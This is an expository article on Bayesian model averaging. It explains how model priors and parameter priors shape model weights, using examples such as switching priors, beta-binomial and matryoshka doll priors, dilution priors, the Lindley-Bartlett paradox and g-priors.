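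The guarantee is only relative to the committee's best single member, and a forecaster who switches models partway through can do far better. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2008) uses two simple models to forecast Oscar Wilde's novel *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time. One predicts each character from the previous character, and the other from the previous two. The second model has many more probabilities to learn, so the first does better for about 100,000 characters and gains a lead of roughly 40,000 bits. The second then predicts better, but it erases that lead only at about character 310,000. Until then BMA behaves like the first model, so it ends up about 40,000 bits behind a forecaster who switched at the right time. Prior odds of 1,000 to 1 for the second model would have offset only 10 bits of the lead.

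Van Erven and colleagues therefore put the prior on sequences of models. Each candidate is a rule such as "use the first model until character 100,000, then the second", and Bayes' theorem weights these rules as it would weight models. By the same proof, if the prior gave half its probability to rules that switch once from the first model to the second, spread evenly over a million possible moments, the committee would lose at most about 21 bits to the best of those rules.

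### When the prior never washes out

Two people who start with different priors usually come to agree as they see more of the same data. According to *Essays on Learning and Induction*, both can be certain of this in advance, provided they assign zero probability to the same events. The condition is needed because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a prior of zero stays zero. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* points out that no finite amount of evidence can raise it.

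Cook (2008), in *musicians drunks and oliver cromwell*, gives the example of a drunk who correctly predicts ten coin tosses out of ten. Someone who began by thinking this ability impossible must still think so, however many more tosses the drunk predicts correctly. The statistician Dennis Lindley called the advice to avoid such priors Cromwell's rule.

Leaving a model off the list has the same effect as giving it a prior of zero. If we think the box holds only 0.2 coins and fair coins, but the coin on the table is a 0.8 coin, the forecast settles at 0.5 and loses 0.193 per toss forever. If the 0.8 coin had a prior of one in a million, it would overtake the fair coin after about 72 tosses.

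Scientists often think of a model only after seeing the data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* discusses Einstein, who found in 1915 that general relativity accounted for an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. Bayes' rule revises probabilities when new data arrive, but it does not determine the prior for a newly invented theory. That prior matters because, as *Inductive Logic* notes, anyone can invent hypotheses that fit the existing data perfectly, and only a low prior can count against them.

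Suppose someone adds a fourth model after the eight tosses, in which the coin was certain to produce exactly that sequence and then land tails forever. Its likelihood is 1. If all four models have a prior of one quarter, it gets 98.6 per cent of the weight, and the forecast of heads falls to 0.01. But before the tosses there were 256 equally good models of this kind, one for each possible sequence. Splitting the prior of one quarter equally among them corrects for choosing the model after seeing the tosses. The matching model then gets 21 per cent of the weight, and the forecast is 0.56.

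The prior also keeps its influence when the models agree about all the data that anyone can collect. Suppose that a run of heads is due to the coin under one model and to the person tossing it under another. Both models give heads a probability of 0.8 when that person tosses the coin, so their Bayes factor is always 1. If a new person tosses the coin, the first model predicts 0.8 and the second 0.5. Equal priors then give a forecast of 0.65, and priors of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.77. More tosses by the first person would not change either forecast.

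Lists of models that grow with the data are a third exception. Suppose researchers add one candidate variable to a regression for every ten observations and give every subset of the variables the same prior. The number of models doubles every ten observations, so the limit in the guarantee rises by 0.1 bits per observation, or 0.069 in natural logarithms. If the log evidence for each wrong model falls behind the true model's by 0.05 per observation, the number of wrong models grows faster than their individual weights shrink relative to the true model's. The true model's share of the weight then falls towards zero, even though the evidence for it over any single wrong model keeps growing. A prior that favours small sets of predictors can prevent this.

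### A prior calculated from earlier data

Earlier data on the same question can supply the model prior. Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *From priors to performance*, calculate each model's marginal likelihood on an earlier dataset, rescale the results to sum to one and use them as the model prior for the new data. The product rule justifies this. If $y_0$ is the earlier dataset, then

$$p(y_0,y\mid M_k)=p(y_0\mid M_k)\;p(y\mid y_0,M_k).$$

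A model's marginal likelihood on two datasets is its marginal likelihood on the earlier data times its marginal likelihood on the new data, where the second factor uses the parameter prior updated on the earlier data. An analyst who uses the first factor, normalized across models, as the model prior and the second as the marginal likelihood gets the same weights as one who pools the two datasets and starts with equal model priors.

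Chen and colleagues apply the method to two trials of the HIV drug zidovudine (AZT). The earlier trial has 822 patients without symptoms, and the new one has 183 patients who also have haemophilia. The outcome is whether a patient died or developed AIDS or a related condition. The 15 candidate models are regressions on every non-empty subset of four variables: treatment, age, race and CD4 count, a measure of immune cells. The last column of the table shows the weights the models would get from an equal prior and the same marginal likelihoods for the new trial.

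| Variables in the model | Prior from the earlier trial | Weight after the new trial | Weight with an equal prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, treatment, CD4 | 0.540 | 0.557 | 0.13 |
| Age, treatment, race, CD4 | 0.254 | 0.238 | 0.12 |
| Treatment, CD4 | 0.100 | 0.103 | 0.13 |
| CD4 only | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.14 |

The new trial hardly changes the weights, because the log marginal likelihoods of the eight models that include the CD4 count differ by less than 0.2. Models that include treatment have a total weight of 0.94, compared with 0.49 under an equal prior. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the support for these models comes mainly from the earlier trial.

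Chen and colleagues' model prior uses the earlier trial at full strength, which would be reasonable if the two groups of patients were interchangeable. But their parameter priors allow for differences between the groups by raising the earlier trial's likelihood to an estimated power between zero and one, so the method is inconsistent. The model prior favours the top model over the CD4-only model by 90 to 1, and raising the earlier marginal likelihoods to the power of one half would cut this to about 9.5 to 1. When they kept only the 103 earlier patients who most resembled the new ones, the weights spread over more models and the leading models changed.

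### A prior that depends on the input

In an ordinary committee, each model has the same weight for every prediction. Slavutsky, Salazar and Blei (2025), in *Input Adaptive Bayesian Model Averaging*, let the weights depend on the case in question, such as a particular patient, because different models may suit different cases. Their prior uses the inputs in the training data, $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and the new input $x$, but none of the outcomes. For a yes-or-no outcome, let $q_j(x)$ be the probability of "yes" under model $j$. The prior is then

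$$p(M_j\mid x_{1:n},x)\;\propto\;q_j(x)\,[1-q_j(x)]\;\prod_{i=1}^{n}q_j(x_i)\,[1-q_j(x_i)].$$

Each factor $q(1-q)$ is largest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, and close to zero when that probability is near 0 or 1. The prior therefore gives more weight to models whose predicted probability for the new case is near 0.5.

In one of the paper's examples, the training inputs alone give the more confident of two models a prior of 0.83. Including the new input lowers that prior. The other model gives "yes" a probability of 0.73 for this input. If the confident model gives "yes" 0.95, its prior falls to 0.53, and if it gives 0.993, its prior falls to 0.14. In the second case, averaging the two models' probabilities with the new prior weights instead of the old ones lowers the forecast from 0.95 to 0.77. The prior falls by the same amount whether or not the confidence is justified,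 so a model that is confident and right has to regain its weight through the observed outcomes.

Slavutsky and colleagues train a neural network to combine the prior with the outcomes. The training objective rewards weights that fit the outcomes and penalizes weights that stray from the prior. The researchers tuned the strength of the penalty for each problem, from 0.05 to 3, whereas the standard objective for approximating Bayes' rule fixes it at 1. The prior's influence on the result therefore depends partly on this tuning.

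They also bound the committee's loss relative to a stronger forecaster, one who can pick a different model for each input. The proof again drops all but one term of a sum, but the bound now grows with every observation. If the committee always gives a weight of 0.9 to the model that forecaster picks, it can lose up to 0.105 each time, or 105 over 1,000 observations. By contrast, an ordinary committee of four models with equal prior probabilities loses at most 1.39 in total relative to its best single member. The proof works for any weights chosen before the outcome is known, so it doesn't favor this prior over others.

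The table shows results on four standard datasets. The first two rows give the share of variation the predictions explain, and the others give the share of correct classifications.

| Dataset | Best single model | Equal votes | Ordinary BMA | Input-dependent prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike sharing | 0.706 | 0.752 | 0.774 | 0.794 |
| California housing | 0.772 | 0.840 | 0.812 | 0.844 |
| Credit risk | 0.634 | 0.676 | 0.648 | 0.684 |
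| Spam | 0.699 | 0.702 | 0.760 | 0.764 |

The new method had the highest score on all four datasets, and Slavutsky and colleagues report that it also beat every competitor on cancer drug response and credit-card fraud. But its lead over the best competitor on those four was between 0.002 and 0.013, similar to or smaller than the variation between runs. On the two classification datasets, other methods gave better-calibrated probabilities. The experiments also don't separate the effect of the prior from that of the neural network, which could learn input-dependent weights with a different prior.

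## How should the prior be spread over many models?

Nobody can choose a trillion prior probabilities one at a time, so analysts need a rule for assigning them. The standard case is a regression that predicts an outcome from some of $p$ candidate predictors. Each subset of predictors gives one model, so there are $2^p$ models, as with the growth regressions, or about a billion when $p = 30$.

The simplest rule, the uniform prior, gives every model the same probability, $2^{-p}$. Drawing a model from this prior amounts to tossing a fair coin to decide whether to include each predictor, so the number of predictors in the model has a mean of $p/2$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt p/2$. With 30 candidates the mean is 15 and the standard deviation is 2.7, and the probability of a model with five predictors or fewer is about one in 6,000. Small models get so little probability because there are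 few of them; only 30 models have one predictor, while 155 million have exactly 15. The uniform prior therefore contradicts the opinion of an analyst who suspects that only two or three of the predictors matter.

The problem gets worse as the number of candidate predictors grows. Berger, García-Donato and Pericchi (2026), in *On Model Prior Probabilities in Variable Selection*, consider a search through a million genes for those related to a disease. The uniform prior implies a 95 per cent probability that between 499,000 and 501,000 of the genes are related to it. The paper also describes a real study of 4,088 genes. A predictor's inclusion probability is the total weight of the models that contain it. Under the uniform prior, most genes' inclusion probabilities stayed near one half after the data were taken into account. Under the beta-binomial prior, one gene reached 0.97 and 97 per cent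 of the genes fell below 0.005.

### Spreading probability over model size

The binomial prior includes each predictor independently with probability $\theta$, so a model with $k$ predictors has prior probability $\theta^k(1-\theta)^{p-k}$. Setting $\theta=1/2$ gives the uniform prior. In their work on economic growth, Sala-i-Martin, Doppelhofer and Miller recommended an expected model size of seven, or $\theta=7/p$. With 30 candidates, the standard deviation of the size is then 2.3, so this is still a confident opinion about how many predictors matter.

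The beta-binomial prior treats $\theta$ as unknown. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, a model with $k$ predictors gets

$$\int_0^1\theta^k(1-\theta)^{p-k}\,d\theta=\frac{k!\,(p-k)!}{(p+1)!}=\frac{1}{p+1}\cdot\frac{1}{\binom pk}.$$

The same integral gave the bent coin's probability of 1/252, or 1/9 × 1/28, for a particular sequence of six heads in eight tosses. For models, the first fraction divides the probability equally among the $p+1$ possible sizes, and the second divides each size's share equally among the models of that size. With 30 predictors, the empty model gets 1/31, each one-predictor model gets 1/930, and each 15-predictor model gets about one part in 4.8 billion. The statistician Harold Jeffreys recommended this division decades before computers made it practical. Other versions replace the flat distribution for $\theta$, which is Beta(1, 1), with another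 Beta(a, b). Raising b favours smaller models.

### The penalty for testing many predictors

An analyst who tests enough irrelevant predictors will find some that fit the data by chance. The marginal likelihood penalizes a model for its own extra parameters but does not correct for this, because the Bayes factor between two given models stays the same however many other predictors the analyst tries. Scott and Berger (2010), in *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem*, conclude that the correction has to come from the model prior.

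The beta-binomial prior supplies one automatically. The prior odds of a model with $k$ predictors against the same model with one more are

$$\frac{\binom p{k+1}}{\binom pk}=\frac{p-k}{k+1}.$$

Under the beta-binomial prior, the odds against adding a given predictor to the empty model are 30 to 1 with 30 candidates and 60 to 1 with 60. If the data favour adding it by a Bayes factor of 20, the larger model is 20 times as probable as the empty one under the uniform prior, but only two thirds as probable under the beta-binomial prior with 30 candidates. Among the same 30 candidates, the odds against adding a tenth predictor are only 2.1 to 1, because if the data have already supported nine, the inclusion probability $\theta$ is probably not tiny.

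Scott and Berger simulated one dataset with ten real predictors of varying strength and up to 90 columns of noise. The table shows how many predictors had an inclusion probability of at least one half.

| Noise columns | Uniform: real predictors found | Uniform: false positives | Beta-binomial: real predictors found | Beta-binomial: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 10 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
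| 40 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 90 | 7 | 10 | 4 | 0 |

With 90 noise columns, more than half of the predictors that the uniform prior selected were noise. The beta-binomial prior produced no false positives but missed three real predictors that the uniform prior had found. With one noise column, the beta-binomial prior did better than the uniform prior, because nearly all the candidates were real and the correction favoured including them.

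The analyst could instead estimate $\theta$ by empirical Bayes. Scott and Berger show that the prior can then collapse onto one model, much as the bent coin's empirical prior collapsed onto one chance of heads. If the empty model has the largest marginal likelihood, even by a small margin, the estimate is $\theta=0$ and the empty model gets a weight of 1.

### Too much weight on the full model

Under the beta-binomial prior, the model with all 30 predictors has the same prior probability as the empty one, 1/31. Beyond 15 predictors, the odds formula falls below one, so adding a predictor raises a model's prior probability. Berger and colleagues reanalysed a Spanish study of childhood obesity with 47 candidate predictors and 591 observations. Under this prior, the most probable model included all 47, which they say is not scientifically viable.

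Berger and colleagues consider requiring that no model have a higher prior probability than a smaller one. But the full model could then be no more probable than any of the 155 million models with 15 predictors, so its probability would be at most 1 in 155 million. A compromise is the Beta(1, 2) prior, under which the total probability of each model size falls linearly, from 1/16 for the empty model to 1/496 for the full one. In the obesity study, the most probable model under this prior had 12 predictors. They reject both the uniform and the flat beta-binomial priors, but find no replacement that suits every problem. The choice depends partly on whether a predictor's prior inclusion probability should fall as the list of candidates grows. That makes sense if the added predictors are irrelevant, but much less sense if there is a scientific case for each.

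The obesity result matters less for averaging than it seems to, because no predictor's inclusion probability differed by more than 0.05 between the flat beta-binomial prior and Beta(1, 2). The full model ranked first among a great many models, but an analyst who averages over them does not have to choose it.

Womack, Taylor-Rodríguez and Fuentes (2015), in *The matryoshka doll prior*, think the beta-binomial penalty is too weak in a different place. A model nests another if it contains all of the other's predictors and at least one more. Data rule out a model that lacks a real predictor quickly, but they rule out a model with one superfluous predictor slowly, and the true model may have an enormous number of such rivals. The matryoshka doll prior therefore fixes each model's probability relative to all the models that nest it:

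$$p(M)=\eta\sum_{M'\text{ nests }M}p(M').$$

When $\eta=1$, each model except the full one has probability equal to the total probability of the larger models that contain it. With two predictors, if the full model has probability $x$, each one-predictor model also has probability $x$, and the empty model has $3x$ because all three other models contain it. These sum to $6x$, so the empty model has probability 1/2 and the others 1/6 each. With $\eta=1$, the empty model has probability 1/2 for any number of predictors. As the number of available predictors grows, the distribution of the number included in the model approaches a Poisson with mean $\ln(1+1/\eta)$. Womack and colleagues recommend either $\eta=1$ or the value that makes this mean equal 1.

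With a mean of 1 and 30 candidates, the odds against adding a first predictor are about 30 to 1, as under the beta-binomial prior. The odds against adding a tenth are about 21 to 1, because 21 candidates remain, compared with 2.1 to 1 under the beta-binomial prior. Womack and colleagues warn against setting $\eta$ from the number of predictors one expects to matter. Expecting ten would require $\eta\approx0.000045$, and once the ten real predictors were in the model, the prior would strongly favour adding false ones.

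### Near-copies

All these rules count models, so they depend on how the analyst has divided up the possibilities. Suppose someone lists the fair coin twice in the three-coin problem, under two names, and gives each of the four entries a prior of one quarter. After six heads in eight tosses, the duplicate raises the fair coin's combined weight from 0.271 to 0.426 and lowers the forecast probability of heads from 0.717 to 0.671. With ten copies the forecast is 0.563. The forecast changes even though the extra entries contain no information about the coin on the table. If the box really held four coins, two of them fair, 0.671 would be correct, so the second entry should count only if it stands for a second possibility.

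In regressions, near-copies arise whenever several predictors measure almost the same thing. George (2010), in *Dilution Priors*, imagines one predictor, $X_1$, that is unrelated to the rest, and a group of others that are nearly identical to each other. Including any one or more of the group has nearly the same effect, so there are effectively only four models: neither, $X_1$ alone, the group alone, and both. A reasonable prior would give each a quarter. With ten predictors in the group, the uniform prior gives "$X_1$ alone" a probability of 1/2,048, and the beta-binomial prior gives it 1/132. Adding more copies lowers both probabilities, even if $X_1$ is the only predictor that affects the outcome.

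George responds with the dilution prior, which divides probability among neighbourhoods of similar models and then among the models in each neighbourhood. He suggests three ways to build one.

In the most faithful method, the analyst repeatedly simulates random outcomes unrelated to the predictors and finds the model of a given size that fits each set best. Each model's prior is the share of simulations in which it fits best. Near-copies tend to fit the same outcomes well, so they split roughly the prior that one of them would get alone. But every simulation requires comparing all the models, which is impractical for long lists.

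A method that needs less computation multiplies each model's prior by the determinant of its predictors' correlation matrix. For two predictors with correlation $r$, the determinant is $1-r^2$, or about 0.1 at a correlation of 0.95. This penalizes a model that contains two near-copies of the same predictor, but not models that contain only one of them. In George's example, the ten models with a single member of the group would all keep their full prior, and together they would still outweigh "$X_1$ alone" by ten to one.

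The last method works for models of any kind. It makes each model's prior proportional to the sum of its distances from all the others. Three equally distant models get 1/3 each, and if two of them move together until they are identical, the priors become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If the distance between two coins is the difference in their chances of heads, and the fair coin is listed twice, the rule gives 1/3 to each extreme coin and 1/6 to each copy, which restores the forecast of 0.717. The rule doesn't always correct fully for copies. With ten copies of the fair coin, their combined prior is 0.45 and the forecast is 0.684, much better than 0.563 but still too low. With no copies, the rule gives the fair coin a prior of only 1/4, because it lies between the other two.

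George himself points out that dilution is wrong for comparing two models, since how they compare should not depend on whether a third is on the list. Dilution also requires a judgement about which models are similar enough to share prior probability. Porwal and Raftery (2023), in *Effect of Model Space Priors on Statistical Inference with Model Uncertainty*, add that such priors are slow to compute, that researchers have shown them to work only for fairly short lists, and that no public software offered them. Stacking avoids the difficulty because it chooses weights by how well the committee predicts held-out data, and a copy of a model already on the list adds nothing to those predictions.

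### Priors that favour short descriptions

Another approach ties a model's prior to the length of its description. Suppose each model is described in binary digits and no description is the beginning of another. If a model whose description has $L$ digits gets the prior probability $2^{-L}$, the probabilities never add up to more than one, even for an infinite list. Ray Solomonoff built a general theory of prediction on this idea in the 1960s, with computer programs as the descriptions. An infinite list of models needs unequal probabilities, because equal ones cannot sum to one. For an endless series of nested models, such as curves with more and more bends, Jeffreys recommended probabilities that shrink by a constant factor at each step.

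The regression priors correspond to different ways of writing down a model. Writing 30 yes-or-no digits, one per predictor, gives the uniform prior. Stating the number of predictors, and then which model of that size it is, gives the beta-binomial prior. Naming the predictors one by one takes $\log_2 30$, or about 4.9, bits for each and gives a prior proportional to $p^{-k}$. This is the complexity prior, $p^{-\kappa k}$ up to normalization, with $\kappa=1$. A larger constant $\kappa$ penalizes each predictor more heavily.

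The table gives the description length, $\log_2(1/\text{prior})$, of a model with each number of predictors out of 30. The committee's total log loss can exceed that model's by at most this many bits, whatever the truth is.

| Prior | No predictors | One | Fifteen | All thirty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Beta-binomial (1, 1) | 5.0 | 9.9 | 32.2 | 5.0 |
| Matryoshka doll, mean 1 | 1.4 | 6.4 | 69 | 109 |
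| Complexity, κ = 1 | 1.4 | 6.3 | 75 | 149 |

The beta-binomial prior cuts the limit for a one-predictor model by 20 bits and raises it for a 15-predictor model by only 2. The last two priors cut the limit for one predictor by another 3.5 bits but more than double the limit for 15. If many predictors are needed, the data have to outweigh a very large prior penalty.

The main objection to these priors is that description length depends on the language. The table contains several languages for the same billion models, and the full model can be the simplest or the most complex depending on which one is used. For general programming languages, the difference in description length is limited, because a program in one can be run in another with a translator of fixed length. But a translator of 1,000 bits allows prior odds to differ by a factor of $2^{1000}$, and a small dataset cannot overcome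 that. The arithmetic also gives no reason to expect the world to be simple in the analyst's language. A more modest defence is that the committee is guaranteed to predict nearly as well as any model with a short description, and the analyst chooses the language so that the plausible models have one.

### What the comparisons found

Porwal and Raftery compared eight model priors, each with three parameter priors, on 14 real datasets with 14 to 3,116 candidate predictors. For each dataset they chose a regression that fitted it well, with at most 30 predictors, and simulated 100 new sets of outcomes from it. They used these to test how well each combination of priors recovered the regression's coefficients and identified its predictors. They also split each dataset into training and test portions 100 times to test predictions. The table shows the results for the parameter prior that did best.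 Errors are relative to the first row, and lower is better. The overall score averages five such measures.

| Model prior | Overall score | Error of point predictions | Error of coefficient intervals | Predictors used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial (1, 1) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| Beta-binomial, expected size 7 | 1.005 | 1.001 | 1.005 | 0.92 |
| Binomial, expected size 7 | 1.052 | 1.000 | 1.150 | 0.84 |
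| Uniform | 1.200 | 1.179 | 1.400 | 1.34 |
| Complexity, κ = 1 | 1.298 | 1.047 | 2.045 | 0.56 |
| Complexity, κ = 2 | 1.787 | 1.255 | 3.652 | 0.41 |

Berger and colleagues advise against the top-ranked prior. Their objection concerns which single model ranks first, while Porwal and Raftery measured averages over all the models, so the two results are compatible. The milder complexity prior predicts better than the uniform prior but ranks below it overall because its coefficient intervals are worse. A committee that leaves out a weak predictor forecasts almost as well, but its interval for that predictor's coefficient can shrink to zero and miss the true value. The choice among the first three rows made almost no difference to point predictions.

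*On the Choice of Model Space Priors and Multiplicity Control* (Ghosh, 2025) compares seven priors, including the matryoshka doll prior, in logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes. Ghosh simulated 25 datasets for each of four scenarios, with 10 or 15 candidate predictors. When only two predictors mattered, the priors with the strongest penalties identified them best because they included fewer irrelevant predictors. When most of the predictors mattered, as in a scenario with seven out of ten, the uniform and flat beta-binomial priors did best, and Beta(1, $p^2$), which has the strongest penalty, did worst. The matryoshka doll prior came between the extremes in both cases, and no prior was best overall. The priors differed much more in their inclusion probabilities than in their coefficient estimates, on which predictions depend. The datasets had at most 300 observations, and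 Ghosh notes that the priors' results become increasingly similar with much more data.

In a third comparison the choice hardly mattered. In *On the Development of Probabilistic Projections of Country-level Progress*, Kaplan, Jude and colleagues (2025) forecast the share of 15-year-olds in 53 countries who reach a minimum standard in reading and mathematics. They listed 31 possible predictors of each country's rate of progress, such as school size and teaching hours, and dropped two that largely duplicated others. They then tried uniform, binomial and beta-binomial priors over models, each with four parameter priors. The KL divergence between the estimated rates of progress and the committee's predictions was virtually the same for all 12 combinations, so they kept the uniform prior. This is weaker evidence than the other two studies provide, because the measure compared the predictions with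 rates for the same countries that supplied the data, and so could not show whether a larger model was fitting noise. No model in the final analysis had a weight above 0.04, so the forecasts were averages over many regressions.

Which model prior does better can also depend on the parameter priors. In their study of growth regressions, Eicher and colleagues found that the uniform prior did better than a binomial prior with an expected model size of seven. Porwal and Raftery found the opposite with all three of their parameter priors, which did not include the one behind Eicher and colleagues' result.

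## Why do priors inside each model change its weight?

A model's parameter prior affects its weight because it determines the model's first forecasts. By the product rule, the marginal likelihood is the probability of the first observation, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on:

$$p(y\mid M)=p(y_1\mid M)\;p(y_2\mid y_1,M)\cdots p(y_n\mid y_1,\dots,y_{n-1},M).$$

With a flat prior, the bent-coin model gives heads a probability of $(h+1)/(m+2)$ after $h$ heads in $m$ tosses. If the coin lands heads three times, then tails, heads, heads, tails, heads, the model gives these outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 1/5, 2/3, 5/7, 1/4 and 2/3. Their product is 1/252, the same marginal likelihood as the integral gave. Any other order of six heads and two tails has different factors but the same product.

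The first factor comes from the parameter prior alone. A vague prior, which spreads its probability far beyond the plausible values, gives a poor first forecast. The model may forecast well after a few observations, but the low early factors stay in the product.

Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, connect this product to cross-validation, which fits a model to part of the data and scores its predictions of the rest. For each $p$ from 1 to $n$, the number of observations, one can average the log score per observation over every way of holding out $p$ observations. These averages sum exactly to the log marginal likelihood. The last tenth of the terms come from forecasts that use less than 5 per cent of the data on average, and the final term uses none. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) covers the same connection and describes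 as odd the fact that the held-out set can be the whole dataset.

### Widening a prior tenfold

Suppose that 25 measurements have an average of 0.5, and that each equals an unknown mean plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. One model fixes the mean at zero. The other gives it a normal prior centred on zero with standard deviation $\tau$, the prior's scale. The Bayes factor in favour of the free-mean model is

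$$\mathrm{BF}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+n\tau^2}}\,\exp\left(\frac{z^2}{2}\cdot\frac{n\tau^2}{1+n\tau^2}\right),$$

where $z$ is the number of standard errors between the average and zero, here 2.5. When $\tau$ is large, the exponential hardly changes and the Bayes factor is roughly proportional to $1/\tau$. The table gives the two models equal prior probabilities.

| Prior scale | Estimate within the free-mean model | Bayes factor for the free-mean model | Its posterior weight | Committee's estimate |
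|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.481 | 3.96 | 0.80 | 0.384 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.156 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.046 | 0.044 | 0.022 |
| 1,000 | 0.500 | 0.0046 | 0.005 | 0.002 |

Widening the prior's scale from 10 to 100 leaves the model's estimate at 0.500 but divides its marginal likelihood by ten. Nearly all of this drop comes from the first measurement. If that measurement is 0.5, its probability density is 0.040 under the model with scale 10 and 0.0040 under the model with scale 100. For the other 24 measurements combined, the two models' densities differ by a factor of only 1.005.

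Yao and colleagues use a similar example to warn that an analyst may regard both scales as essentially flat. Doing so is safe with only one model, but in a committee the wider prior has the same effect on the weights as cutting the model's prior odds tenfold, which lowers its log odds by 2.30. If the true mean is 0.5, each measurement adds 0.125 on average to the log Bayes factor, so the model needs about 18 more measurements to make up the loss.

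In a blog post, Daniel Simpson, one of Yao's co-authors, points out that the marginal likelihood depends on the whole prior, including the probability it puts on implausible values. A prior with a scale of 100 puts more than 99 per cent of its probability outside the range from −1 to 1. Simpson therefore prefers to compare models by their predictions after fitting them to data.

### The Lindley–Bartlett paradox

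As $\tau$ grows without limit, the Bayes factor falls to zero whatever the data. Even if the 25 measurements average 1.0, five standard errors from zero, the free-mean model is less probable when its prior scale $\tau$ is above about 54,000. This is Bartlett's paradox, which, according to *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025), comes from Bartlett's 1957 comment on a paper Dennis Lindley published the same year.

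*The Bayesian Way* (2025) points out that the order of the limits matters. For a fixed prior scale, the Bayes factor in favor of a nonzero mean grows without bound as the average moves away from zero. If the scale goes to infinity first, no average is large enough to make the Bayes factor favor a nonzero mean.

Lindley's own version keeps the prior fixed and increases the sample size. If the average stays 2.5 standard errors from zero, a significance test gives a p-value of 0.012 at every sample size, which most researchers would treat as evidence against a zero mean. With a prior scale of 1, the Bayes factor favours the free-mean model by 4 to 1 with 25 measurements, but the zero-mean model by 4.4 to 1 with 10,000 and by 44 to 1 with a million. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) notes that this happens for almost any choice of prior. With a million measurements, the average is only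 0.0025, and the prior gives very little probability to means so close to zero. If the true mean is some fixed number other than zero, $z$ grows with the sample and the Bayes factor eventually favours the free-mean model.

Harold Jeffreys briefly mentioned the result in 1939, as *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) points out. It is most awkward for statisticians who want a parameter prior that adds no information. Villa and Walker (2015) explain in *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* that an infinite variance seems the natural choice for such a prior, but with it the analyst always selects the zero-mean model.

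A flat prior over all numbers is "improper", meaning that its total probability is infinite. Multiplying it by any constant leaves the estimate within the model unchanged, because the constant cancels, but it also multiplies the marginal likelihood by that constant, so the model's weight is arbitrary. Steel explains that improper priors are safe only for parameters common to all the models, because the constant then cancels from the weights as well.

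### The g-prior and the unit information prior

In a regression, each coefficient needs a prior scale, and the coefficients may be in different units. The g-prior, which Arnold Zellner proposed in 1986, reduces the choice to one number, $g$. The coefficients have a normal prior centred on zero with covariance matrix

$$g\,\sigma^2(Z^{\top}Z)^{-1},$$

where $Z$ is the table of predictor values, measured from their averages, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Without the factor $g$, this is the covariance matrix of the ordinary least-squares estimates. The prior therefore assumes that the coefficients have the same pattern of correlations as their estimates, with $g$ times the variance. Changing a predictor's units does not affect the weights.

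The marginal likelihood then has a simple form. For a model with $k$ predictors that explains a share $R^2$ of the variation in the outcome, Steel gives

$$p(y\mid M)\;\propto\;(1+g)^{(n-1-k)/2}\,\left[1+g(1-R^2)\right]^{-(n-1)/2}.$$

Each extra predictor divides the marginal likelihood by $\sqrt{1+g}$, and the improvement in fit has to make up for it.

The unit information prior sets $g=n$. The least-squares estimates use $n$ observations, so multiplying their variance by $n$ gives a prior with about as much information as one observation. In the example of the 25 measurements, this is the prior with a scale of 1. For large samples, the log Bayes factors behave like BIC. With a single predictor, changing the predictor by one standard deviation typically changes the outcome by about one standard deviation of the noise under this prior. If real effects are usually a tenth of that size, the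 prior is ten times too wide, and the Bayes factor in favor of a predictor with a real effect can be nearly ten times smaller than it would be with a prior of the right width.

Carmen Fernández, Eduardo Ley and Steel recommend a benchmark prior that sets $g$ to the larger of $n$ and the square of the number of candidate predictors. One set of growth data has 72 countries and 41 candidates, so the benchmark is $g=1{,}681$, while the unit information prior has $g=72$. Each added predictor divides the marginal likelihood by 41 under the benchmark and by 8.5 under the unit information prior. If a regression already explains 50 per cent of the variation, another predictor has to raise that to 55 per cent under the benchmark, or 53 per cent under the unit information prior, to keep the marginal likelihood from falling. The benchmark penalty rises with the number of candidates, much like the odds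 against adding a predictor under the beta-binomial model prior.

A fixed $g$ also limits how strong the evidence can be. With five observations, one predictor and $g=5$, even a perfect fit gives a Bayes factor of only 14.7 over the model with no predictors. Steel reports that putting a prior on $g$ alleviates certain paradoxes of this kind.

### Leaving out the first forecasts

Another response is to let each model learn from some of the data before scoring it. Fong and Holmes tested this on 100 simulated observations from a straight line with a slope of 0.5. They compared a constant, a straight line and a quadratic curve, and varied the prior scale of the slope and the quadratic coefficient. Their marginal likelihoods, with an equal model prior, give these weights:

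| Prior scale | Constant | Straight line (true) | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.0003 |

Widening the prior's scale from 1 to 100 divided the line's marginal likelihood by about 95 and the quadratic's by about 9,200. The quadratic's fell more because the wider prior applies to two of its coefficients and only one of the line's.

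Fong and Holmes then used 10, 50 or 90 per cent of the data only for training, scored the forecasts of the rest, and averaged the scores over many random splits. The straight line had the best score for every prior scale and training share, but larger training shares made the models harder to tell apart. With the widest prior, the line's lead over the quadratic fell from 1.39 with 10 per cent of the data for training to 0.18 with 90 per cent, after rescaling both scores to the full dataset.

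This score has the same form as one version of the intrinsic Bayes factor, which James Berger and Luis Pericchi introduced in 1996 so that analysts could use improper priors. The analyst updates the prior on a small training sample, calculates the Bayes factor from the remaining data, and averages over the possible training samples. The resulting weights depend on the size of the training sample. Fong and Holmes concede that the score lacks full coherence, which would make it independent of how the analyst divides the data.

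### A simulation with the true model on the list

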